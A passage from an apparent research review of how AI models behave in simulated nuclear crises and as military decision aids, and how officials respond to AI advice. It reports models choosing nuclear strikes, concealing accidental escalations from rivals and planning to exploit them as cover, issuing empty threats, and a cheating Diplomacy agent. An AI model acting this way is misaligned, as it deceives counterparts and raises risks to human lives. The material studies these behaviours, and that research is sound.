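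Claude made a similar mistake in a 12-turn standoff. On turn 11 it led by almost four points and needed a lead of five to win. It noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities (850) and won outright. In another game, Gemini suggested that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might conceal a real strike, but still forecast another threat.

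In each case, the losing model's output had mentioned the danger but gave it too little weight. Kramár and colleagues' cheating Diplomacy agent poses the same problem. A decision aid could reason through many steps and still fail this way if it assumed that a rival would behave at a deadline as it had before.

### Threats and credibility

The rival de-escalated on the next turn 25 percent of the time after an action in the nuclear part of the scale. For actions of 450 points or more, the figure is 18 percent in Payne's main text and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival de-escalated after 27 percent of them.

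Payne concludes that threats rarely worked, but does not report how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Without that rate, it is unclear whether threats made de-escalation more or less likely. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34. Although GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its threats, rivals de-escalated after 27 percent of them, compared with 29 percent of Claude's.

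In these games, the models de-escalated only by reducing violence. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices. Payne suggests that training may make it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The instructions could also be responsible, since several scenarios included warnings that backing down would cause allies to defect or encourage further challenges.

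Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played a copy of itself, both sides found each other credible and escalated to nuclear actions by turn 4, and the game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns and neither went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons. Each result comes from a single game. They show that equally matched players who find each other credible may or may not fight, depending on what each has credibly promised to do.

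### Accidents that nobody admitted

Once a model chose an action in the nuclear part of the scale, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would make that action one to three steps more severe. Only the side responsible knew it was an accident. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games.

No model told its rival that an escalation was unintended, although the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so. The rivals interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression, the kind of misunderstanding that leads to lasting conflict in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's theoretical model. Some models planned to benefit from the confusion. Claude thought an accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear moves, and GPT-5.2 thought one might make it look dangerously unpredictable.

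Payne compares this to the human tendency to blame other people's behaviour on their character instead of their circumstances. However, it may have been reasonable for a rival to assume that Claude meant what it did. Claude went further than it had signalled in 60 to 70 percent of its more forceful actions, while accidents affected at most 15 percent of nuclear actions, so the assumption would usually have been right. The side that had the accident was better placed to correct the error, but an aggressor would also have had a reason to claim that its attack was an accident.

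### How often did the models use nuclear weapons?

In *AI Arms and Influence*, both sides made at least a nuclear signal in 95 percent of games. Such a signal could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The paper also reports that at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, a figure repeated in King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. These are different measures, though both may equal 20 of 21 games.

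The figure for nuclear use may be too high. It appears to count every action that scores 450 points or more, but two of these actions, at 850 and 950 points, are threats to attack cities. According to an appendix, models made such threats three times without the full territorial effects, which apply only after either side has crossed the nuclear threshold. By the same measure, Claude used nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent.

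All-out nuclear attacks on cities occurred three times. Gemini chose one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose less severe actions, scored at 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000. Payne explains this in the main text, but several footnotes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, and one passage describes it as willing to wage one. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, correctly describes two of the attacks as accidents.

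The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the accident rule. Accidents could only make an action more severe, and some of the published totals for each model include them. The post also notes that the game ended immediately after both accidental attacks, so neither side had a chance to explain or respond. This criticism weakens any comparison of how far each model chose to escalate, but it does not affect the finding that models often chose limited nuclear strikes.

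### How prompts and settings change escalation

If temperament matters so much in these games, it is important to know how easily it can change. Elbaum and Panter repeated a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' simulation in July 2025 with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They changed either the instructions or the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Each version ran ten times:

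| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to plan for unwanted reactions by rivals | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only about 8 percent. When instructed to consider de-escalation, the model took no nuclear actions.

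Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they gave every nation the same instructions, so their experiment does not show how a restrained model would fare against an aggressive one. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. Payne's open-ended games suggest that restraint by one side may encourage the other to apply pressure, at least when the rules reward escalation.

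Goals may matter as much as instructions about restraint. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The AI players avoided war when they could set their own aims, even after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a list, so the absence of set goals may not fully explain why the results differ from Payne's.

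### Asking the same model again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test of individual decisions. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that emphasised the danger or mentioned a nuclear strike. Each model answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

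In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 percent (GLM-4.7) of responses. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended actual use in less than 2 percent of responses. In Payne's games, by contrast, nuclear use was nearly universal. The benchmark asks for one decision at a time and has no opponent who responds, so it doesn't test what a model recommends when it is losing after ten turns of fighting. It also includes newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne's games did.

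The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five responses agreed for only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and this rate ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 percent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some responses and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that obtained a copy of its rival's decision aid would need to ask each question many times, and might learn only the odds of each answer.

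The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the added sentences did. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea, 20 percent when advising Pakistan and 10 percent when advising the United States. The largest increase from the added sentences was about 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek. Jensen and colleagues note that some of the differences between countries may reflect real policies. For example, a quarter of the responses they reviewed for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

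### The language in which a model reasons

A rival's aid may also behave differently in another language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a country that could not retaliate. A nuclear attack guaranteed victory, but in one scenario the nuclear-armed country was certain to win without it. Each model faced each scenario 30 times in each of four languages.

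In that scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked 40 percent of the time in English but never in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53 to 13 percent. Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 93 to 17 percent when neither side was ahead, but only from 97 to 90 percent when only an attack could prevent defeat. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, attacked most of the time in every language.

In a further test with Claude Sonnet, the language of reasoning affected how often the model attacked more than the language of the prompt did. With an English prompt, the model attacked in 93 percent of cases when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80 and 7 percent. When reasoning in Japanese, the model more often brought up the moral cost of an attack, which was not mentioned in the prompt. A government that tested its rival's commercial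 model in its own language could therefore misjudge the advice that the rival's officials receive in theirs.

### What can games without people show?

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that games between AI models provide information about the models, not about people. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure. They say Payne is more careful on this point than most headlines. Payne writes that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

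Panda and Reddie also doubt that the models' escalation reveals much about strategy. Models train on many works about threats and resolve but few about how to end a war or accept defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing the threat. Officials may express more doubt in private, but those discussions rarely become training data.

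League and Dawson agree that AI-only games provide little evidence about how people would fight, but reply that the models themselves are worth studying because future decisions may come from people and AI systems working together. A state that knows which model its rival uses, and how that model tends to behave, may predict the rival better. They also suggest that the design of the games may cause the escalation, rather than the training texts. They propose to test this with a few hundred runs of one fixed version of a model in one scenario, varying only whether the model has a set goal and whether it chooses from a list of moves.

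Games played only between AI models are better evidence of what a decision aid might recommend than of what a state would do, because officials may reject or misread the aid's advice.

### Has any study isolated depth of reasoning?

None of these crisis studies varied how many steps a model reasons about its opponent while keeping its temperament, instructions and scenario the same. Payne compared three different models, which differed in their willingness to escalate as well as in their forecasts. Elbaum and Panter instructed the model to plan for rivals' reactions and to reduce the chance of unwanted ones. The first part probably made the model think more about its opponents, but either part could have caused the lower escalation.

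A few experiments changed how much a model reasons in general:

- In Touchent's unnecessary-attack scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked more than twice as often when told to write all of its analysis in English as it did with the ordinary English prompt. But the opponent could not respond, so there was little to predict.
- *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes a game in which an impostor must kill crew members without being discovered. When the researchers raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort, its win rate as the impostor fell from 58 to 21 percent over 24 matches. It kept waiting for a chance to kill without witnesses while the crew completed their tasks.
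- *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested how carefully models answer questions about conflicts. Longer reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate from 17 to 8 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 26 to 20 percent, but GPT-5.4-mini's rate changed little, from 6 to 9 percent.

More reasoning therefore had no consistent effect, and none of these experiments measured whether the additional reasoning was about what the opponent believed.

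A better experiment would use the same version of one model on both sides of a crisis, with the same leader, goal and information about payoffs. War would cost both sides enough that each preferred some settlement. Each side would receive its rival's signal before acting, so that bluffs could work. The only difference would be the forecasting instructions:

1. At depth one, the model predicts the rival's action from the rival's interests and past moves.
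2. At depth two, it first works out what the rival expects it to do, and then predicts the rival's action.
3. At depth three, it also works out what the rival thinks it expects.

All three versions would write the same amount, adding neutral analysis of matters such as supplies where needed, so that the effect of reasoning more deeply about the opponent isn't confused with the effect of reasoning at greater length.

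The researchers would first need to run two checks. They could use Zhang and Sarkar's ring game to confirm that the instructions produce different depths of reasoning. They would also give each version some gambles with known odds and no opponent. If one version took more risks, its instructions would have changed its risk tolerance, and the researchers would need to reword them.

Models at each depth would then play models at every depth in both roles, making nine pairings. All nine are needed because the effect may depend on the exact depths and not only on which side's is greater, as it did in the earlier bluffing example. Detecting a rise in the risk of war from 20 to 30 percent would take about 290 games per pairing, or roughly 2,600 in total. By comparison, each pair of models in Payne's study played six games.

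Other versions of the experiment could give one side more accurate forecasts without deeper reasoning, and vary whether its rival knows about the advantage. The researchers would record wars, bluffs, attacks on bluffing opponents, forecast errors and each side's final payoff. They would then need to repeat the experiment with different models on each side, because copies of one model may share conventions that real rivals lack, as DORA's results in Diplomacy showed.

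## Wargames and experiments with human decision-makers

An AI decision aid can affect a crisis only through people. Officials may trust its forecast, ignore it or misread it, and a rival state may change its plans because of what it believes the aid can do. A large difference between two states' aids may therefore lead to only a small difference in their decisions, or even one in the opposite direction.

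Suppose that officials must judge whether a rival is bluffing. Alone, they are right 60 percent of the time, and their aid is right 80 percent of the time. When the two disagree, the officials adopt the aid's answer with probability *f*, whether or not it is right. Their final accuracy, in percent, is

60 + *f* × (80 − 60)

If the first state's officials give way to their aid in one disagreement out of five, they are right 64 percent of the time. A rival has equally good officials and a worse aid, which is right only 70 percent of the time, but its officials are right 66 percent of the time if they give way in three disagreements out of five. Officials do best if they give way only when the aid is right, which would raise the first state's accuracy to 92 percent if its officials and its aid made their mistakes independently.

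Unequal aids could lead to unequal decisions by three routes:

- *Better forecasts.* An aid predicts the rival more accurately, and officials act on the prediction.
- *Misplaced confidence.* Officials follow the aid when it is wrong, or take risks because they overestimate how well it understands the rival.
- *Changed beliefs about the rival.* Officials act differently because of what they think the other side's AI can do, whether or not they are right.

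### Can AI models predict what officials will do?

An aid that forecasts a rival government's choices has to predict people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 107 national security experts who played a wargame in 21 teams. In the scenario, a US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first advised the president on rules for using a new autonomous weapon. Whatever the teams advised, the president then set the weapon to fire automatically, and it killed Chinese crew members by mistake. The teams then had to plan what to do next.

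The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate whole teams, including their discussions. The rates at which GPT-3.5 and the experts chose each action did not differ significantly for 13 of the 21 available actions. For GPT-4, the number was 8. With so few human teams, the comparison could miss sizeable differences, so these counts probably overstate the agreement.

Both models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but they gave the new weapon a larger role. GPT-3.5 tended to let it fire by itself, while GPT-4 tended to let it choose targets but leave the firing to people. GPT-3.5 recommended firing on the Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

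The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Writing longer discussions led the models to make more aggressive choices, which were closer to those of the experts.

Changing the simulated players' ages, genders and careers made no significant difference, and neither did describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. An aid with this weakness would make the same forecast for a cautious government and a reckless one, even if its users correctly told it which one they faced.

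Both models are now obsolete, and the responses of the newer models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark did vary with the country they were advising. This does not show that they would correctly predict any government's behavior.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, made a newer comparison with people. They gave six models the same briefings and options as student teams in exercises about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a team chose one economic, one security and one political action. The models made the same choice as the students this often:

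| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 22.5% |

Each choice had three to six options, so random guesses would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. By round 2, no model did clearly better than chance. Agreement declined partly because the wildfire exercise, where it was highest, had only one round.

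The number of decisions suggests that only one student team played each role, so nobody knows how often a second team would have made the same choices. If two teams would agree only half the time, a model that matches the students 54 percent of the time is doing as well as anyone could expect. The models also made their own decisions, and might match the students more often if asked to forecast what a particular group would do.

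Many studies of AI models in crises have no human comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which describes a bargaining game over Greenland between AI models, lists this among its limitations. *AI Arms and Influence* also lacks a human comparison, so readers cannot tell from the frequent nuclear strikes in its games whether officials would have been more restrained under the same rules.

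### Playing against an AI-run Russia

Officials could also use a model to rehearse a crisis. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries play against a Russian side run by AI. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) identifies the model as "ChatGPT 4.0", which was already old. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, with a naval escort.

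The institute's instructions assigned weights to Russia's priorities and to the institutions that influence its decisions, with the greatest weight on Putin's regime. They also penalised escalation according to the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by the same amount if diplomatic opposition grew. In each of five turns, the model had to produce a single national decision, which a referee checked only for obvious errors.

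The model combined different kinds of pressure well. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that portrayed Norway as the aggressor, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. In response, some attachés wanted to remain assertive, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognised the mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and limited force as typically Russian.

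But the experts found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, contacted another leader privately or reacted out of proportion. The instructions probably explain some of this restraint, because they penalised escalation and did not describe Putin's personality or attitude to risk. The model's plans also did not account for the shortages, corruption and poor communication that hamper real Russian operations. It made factual errors too. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the maritime convention it cited does not allow the "safety zone" it had declared. The model also offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

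The attachés had trouble working out what their opponent wanted. The model's explanations described what a move would achieve but not why the model had rejected the alternatives. Some moves, such as a proposal for a UN conference on the Arctic environment, did not seem to serve any larger aim. Some players concluded that the pressure would continue whatever NATO did. A government that believes this about a rival has little reason to offer mutual restraint. The deceived receiver in the earlier ultimatum game stopped bargaining for much the same reason.

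The institute did not run the same game with people playing Russia, or measure whether the attachés became better at predicting Russian behaviour. The experts could judge whether the model's moves were plausible, but nobody can check what Russia would have done in an invented crisis. If the experts are right, officials who rehearsed with this model might learn to expect a calmer rival than the real one, and be too confident in their preparation.

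### When do people follow AI advice?

Officials may rely too heavily on automated advice, which psychologists call *automation bias* and which is dangerous when a forecast is wrong. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject such advice even when it is good, which makes an accurate forecast useless.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

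In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of aircraft in practice rounds. The public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public also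 took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion, rejecting correct advice in 44 to 45 percent of trials. This result is hard to interpret because the rejections seem to include people who already had the right answer and no reason to change it, since the number of trials matches the expected total for all easier rounds with AI advice.

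Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made little difference. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is accurate, but a government that exaggerated its aid's record could make its own officials too trusting.

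The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults. Kahn and colleagues describe its results as a Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. Officials who have had one briefing on a new aid may be overconfident in the same way. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". In a separate article, Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI.

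Improving an aid may not reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more of this bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The state with the better aid could therefore be slower to notice the aid's errors. If a rival exploited a weakness in a usually reliable aid, the people who were supposed to check the aid might do little to stop it.

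People can also underuse good advice. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Both habits would reduce the advantage a state gets from a good decision aid.

These experiments support the idea that misplaced confidence can lead to bad decisions, but in tasks much simpler than a crisis, such as identifying aircraft. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports automation bias in a simulated crisis modelled on a real false alarm of nuclear attack. None of these studies tested advice about an opponent who was trying to predict how people would use that advice.

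### Expecting a deeper opponent

People also change their own decisions when they think they are facing AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-person guessing game won by the number closest to two thirds of the average. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, for a prize of £3.

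The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share who chose 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4 to 15 percent. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to it, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number so everyone could share the prize. This fits Alaoui and Penta's theory that how deeply players reason depends on what they expect of their opponent.

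The students were wrong about the models, both of which chose 50. The mistake did not hurt them in this game, because any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50. A choice of 0, for example, makes the target about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. The same mistake would have hurt them in the 11–20 game.

The students always faced the models after playing against people, so some of the change may have come from practice. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session most open to this problem, the difference in averages fell from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. People might also have different expectations of newer models.

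A belief about a rival's aid could affect a crisis even if nobody used the aid. In the earlier bluffing example, a weak defender bluffs much less often if it knows that the challenger has an aid that is 80 percent accurate. Suppose the defender expects the challenger to use such an aid, but the challenger's officials ignore it and still attack after half of all threats. The total chance of an attack falls from 37.5 percent to about 19 percent because the defender bluffs less. The chance of war with a strong defender stays at 12.5 percent.

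### Not knowing what a rival's AI can do

A government may know that its rival uses AI but not how well the AI works or who follows its advice. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested how this uncertainty affects a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival.

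CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an estimate that the rival's AI capability was about equal to their own state's. The other knew that the rival had AI but not how the rival used it. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which followed a script that escalated over three rounds whatever the players did.

In the first round, each player chose three measures from a list of 24, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. In later rounds, the players chose military responses and targets:

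| | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest measures chosen in round 1 (level 1) | 10 | 4 |
| Medium measures chosen in round 1 (level 3) | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Preferred military target | Decision-making systems | Weapons |
| Response to widespread attacks in round 3 | Limited strikes | More forceful conventional strikes |

Players who knew about the rival's AI expected it to detect mild signals, so they used such signals more often. Players who did not know about it used stronger measures to test the rival's abilities and resolve. They also wanted more diplomatic contact and surveillance, but worried that the rival might misinterpret the surveillance. By round 3, they argued for hitting hard to prevent a larger war, partly to make up for what they did not know.

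In CSIS's main comparisons, the groups' round 3 responses differed by a statistically significant amount, but the average severity of their first response, their choice of targets and their estimates of nuclear risk did not. CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. But with about 15 players in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a large effect. The players also talked with others in their group before choosing, so a few persuasive people could have caused the difference in round 3.

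The CSIS experiment tested the effect of uncertainty about a rival's AI, not the effect of having worse AI than the rival. No group faced a rival with much better AI or with no AI, and CSIS recommends adding such groups. The rival also followed a script, so the game cannot show whether harder strikes would have made it back down or escalate further.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

*Out of the Loop* tests the effect of a more extreme belief, that a rival has handed a computer the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A state might do this to make a threat believable. Leaders may be unwilling to carry out a nuclear threat that would bring retaliation, but a machine would carry it out unless its programmers had designed it not to.

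In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British people to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles. Everyone first read a vague warning, then a version with an explicit nuclear threat. In the second version, either Putin would decide whether to launch or an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

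In a survey of 800 members of the public, people put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. Automation also raised the share who strongly opposed defying the threat from 11 to 20 percent. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer made them significantly less willing to defy Russia.

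Schwartz and Horowitz also surveyed 117 members of the UK Parliament, who read all three versions. Their average answers were:

| | Vague warning | Putin decides | AI system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies Russia | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

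The members of Parliament were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the one Putin controlled, but they did not find it significantly more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the members may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Since the members read both versions, some may also have felt they ought to answer them differently.

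The scenario stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, establishing these facts would be one of the main difficulties. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), points out that states would have a reason to bluff about automation if it made threats more effective. A rival could hardly check such a claim, because no government would share the software. The challenger in the bluffing example had the same difficulty proving that it had an aid.

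An automatic launch system also differs from a decision aid because it takes the choice away from people. A state with a better aid can still back down, so the aid does not make its threats more believable in the way that automatic launch does. The surveys therefore support the idea that beliefs about a rival's AI can change decisions, but they do not show how officials would react to a rival with better advice.

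### The untested case of unequal advisers

None of these studies gave opposing groups of people aids of different quality and let them play out a crisis. Kahn and colleagues' cadets had an AI adviser but no opponent, while the NATO attachés faced an AI opponent without having an adviser. An AI opponent's mistakes may give the other side an opportunity, but an AI adviser's mistakes can lead its own side into a war. People may also distrust an AI opponent yet rely too much on an AI adviser.

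Of the three routes, experiments therefore most directly support changed beliefs about the rival, although most of this evidence comes from surveys and a small guessing game. The evidence for misplaced confidence comes from simple tasks. Better forecasts have the least support, because none of the experiments reviewed here tested whether accurately predicting a rival led to better decisions in a crisis.

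The stakes were also small or imaginary. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course grade, and the members of Parliament faced no real consequences for defying Russia. Real danger might make officials check an aid's advice more carefully, or leave them too little time to check it.

A wargame large enough to measure the risk of war directly would be impractical. Suppose it needed about 290 games for each pairing, like the AI experiment proposed earlier. With two teams of five experts in each game, a single pairing would take 2,900 people, 27 times as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited. Researchers could learn more from fewer people by recording each official's forecast of what the rival will do, before and after the aid's advice, and then the official's decision. Varying the aid's accuracy and the other side's knowledge of it would help to separate the three routes.

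## What real systems and past crises show

Armed forces use AI in war mainly to find and strike targets. Much less is publicly known about software that forecasts what a rival government will decide. The closest historical parallel is from the 1980s, when Soviet intelligence used hundreds of warning signs and a computer model to try to predict an American nuclear attack.

### Targeting tools and forecasting tools

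The best-documented American system is the Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir. It grew out of a project the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect objects in surveillance footage. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), it now combines many sources of data on one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons. In a public demonstration it also proposed courses of action, but these were all ways to strike a target the user had already selected. To test a course of action in a crisis, software would also have to estimate how the other government would respond.

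Every US combatant command was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal programme with stable funding by the end of September.

In April 2026, weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, DefenseScoop reported that several American commands were using Maven in real conflicts. The extent of its role in the war is disputed. A former senior defence official said that people who had watched the public demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. Finding and striking targets does not require a model of the opponent's reasoning, so the war offers little evidence about whether an aid can predict what a government believes or will do.

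Thunderforge is closer to the decision aids that matter here. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. According to MeriTalk, its AI agents simulate wargames and refine proposed plans. *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (Defense One, 2025) reported that by June, US Indo-Pacific Command was about to try it in an exercise against a simulated enemy. But a simulated enemy may follow a script, or respond to American moves without modeling what the Americans expect it to do. The system's greatest benefit may even be saving staff time, as The Maritime Executive (2025) pointed to the hundreds of hours that staff spend collecting data for a plan.

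China wants similar software. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of requests for proposals that China's armed forces published in 2023 and 2024, and found demand for AI decision support among many other uses. The Decoder reports that Chinese leaders hope such systems will anticipate an adversary's movements and make up for their forces' lack of combat experience. The requests show what the armed forces want to buy, which may differ from what they have. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that one Chinese decision aid is in use at battalion level. The report is unconfirmed, and the 43 percent advantage it cites is in decision speed, not in how well the system predicts an opponent.

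A general-purpose model can serve as either kind of tool, because an officer can ask the same chatbot to summarise a file or to guess a rival's next move. The US military used Claude during its raid on Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, and xAI has agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Kenneth Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that such models already shape the discussions of human strategists. This evidence doesn't show which state has the better opponent model, or whether any state has a good one.

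### The signs the KGB looked for

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its senior officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might launch a nuclear first strike. The KGB began a programme to detect such an attack in advance. It was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", though some sources call it VRYAN, adding the Russian word for "surprise".

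KGB officers abroad, and later their East German colleagues in the Stasi, looked for departures from normal life. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn’t* describes signs on their list, including unusually full car parks at the White House, large blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and transfers of wealth to banks in neutral countries. By 1986 the list had 292 indicators. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, explains that the Stasi reported being able to cover 226 of them to some degree.

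A list this long is bound to produce false alarms. If each of those 226 signs had a 1 percent chance of appearing in any fortnight for an innocent reason, independently of the rest, at least one would appear in about 90 percent of fortnights. A warning should therefore depend on how many signs appear and which ones. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no evidence that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked or weighted the signs.

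Some of the KGB's indicators also described how the Warsaw Pact, rather than the United States, would prepare for war. Fischer points to stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle as examples. The United States kept about a third of its strategic nuclear forces on permanent alert and could ready the rest quickly, so it could have attacked without such preparations. The KGB had in effect used its own side's habits as the level-0 anchor for its opponent.

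### A computer model of relative strength

The KGB also had a computer model, described in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board, which advises the US president on intelligence, based its account partly on secret sources, and the government declassified much of the report in 2015. The KGB reportedly started running the model in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted items of data, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date, and the Politburo received results every month.

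The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it:

| Soviet rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
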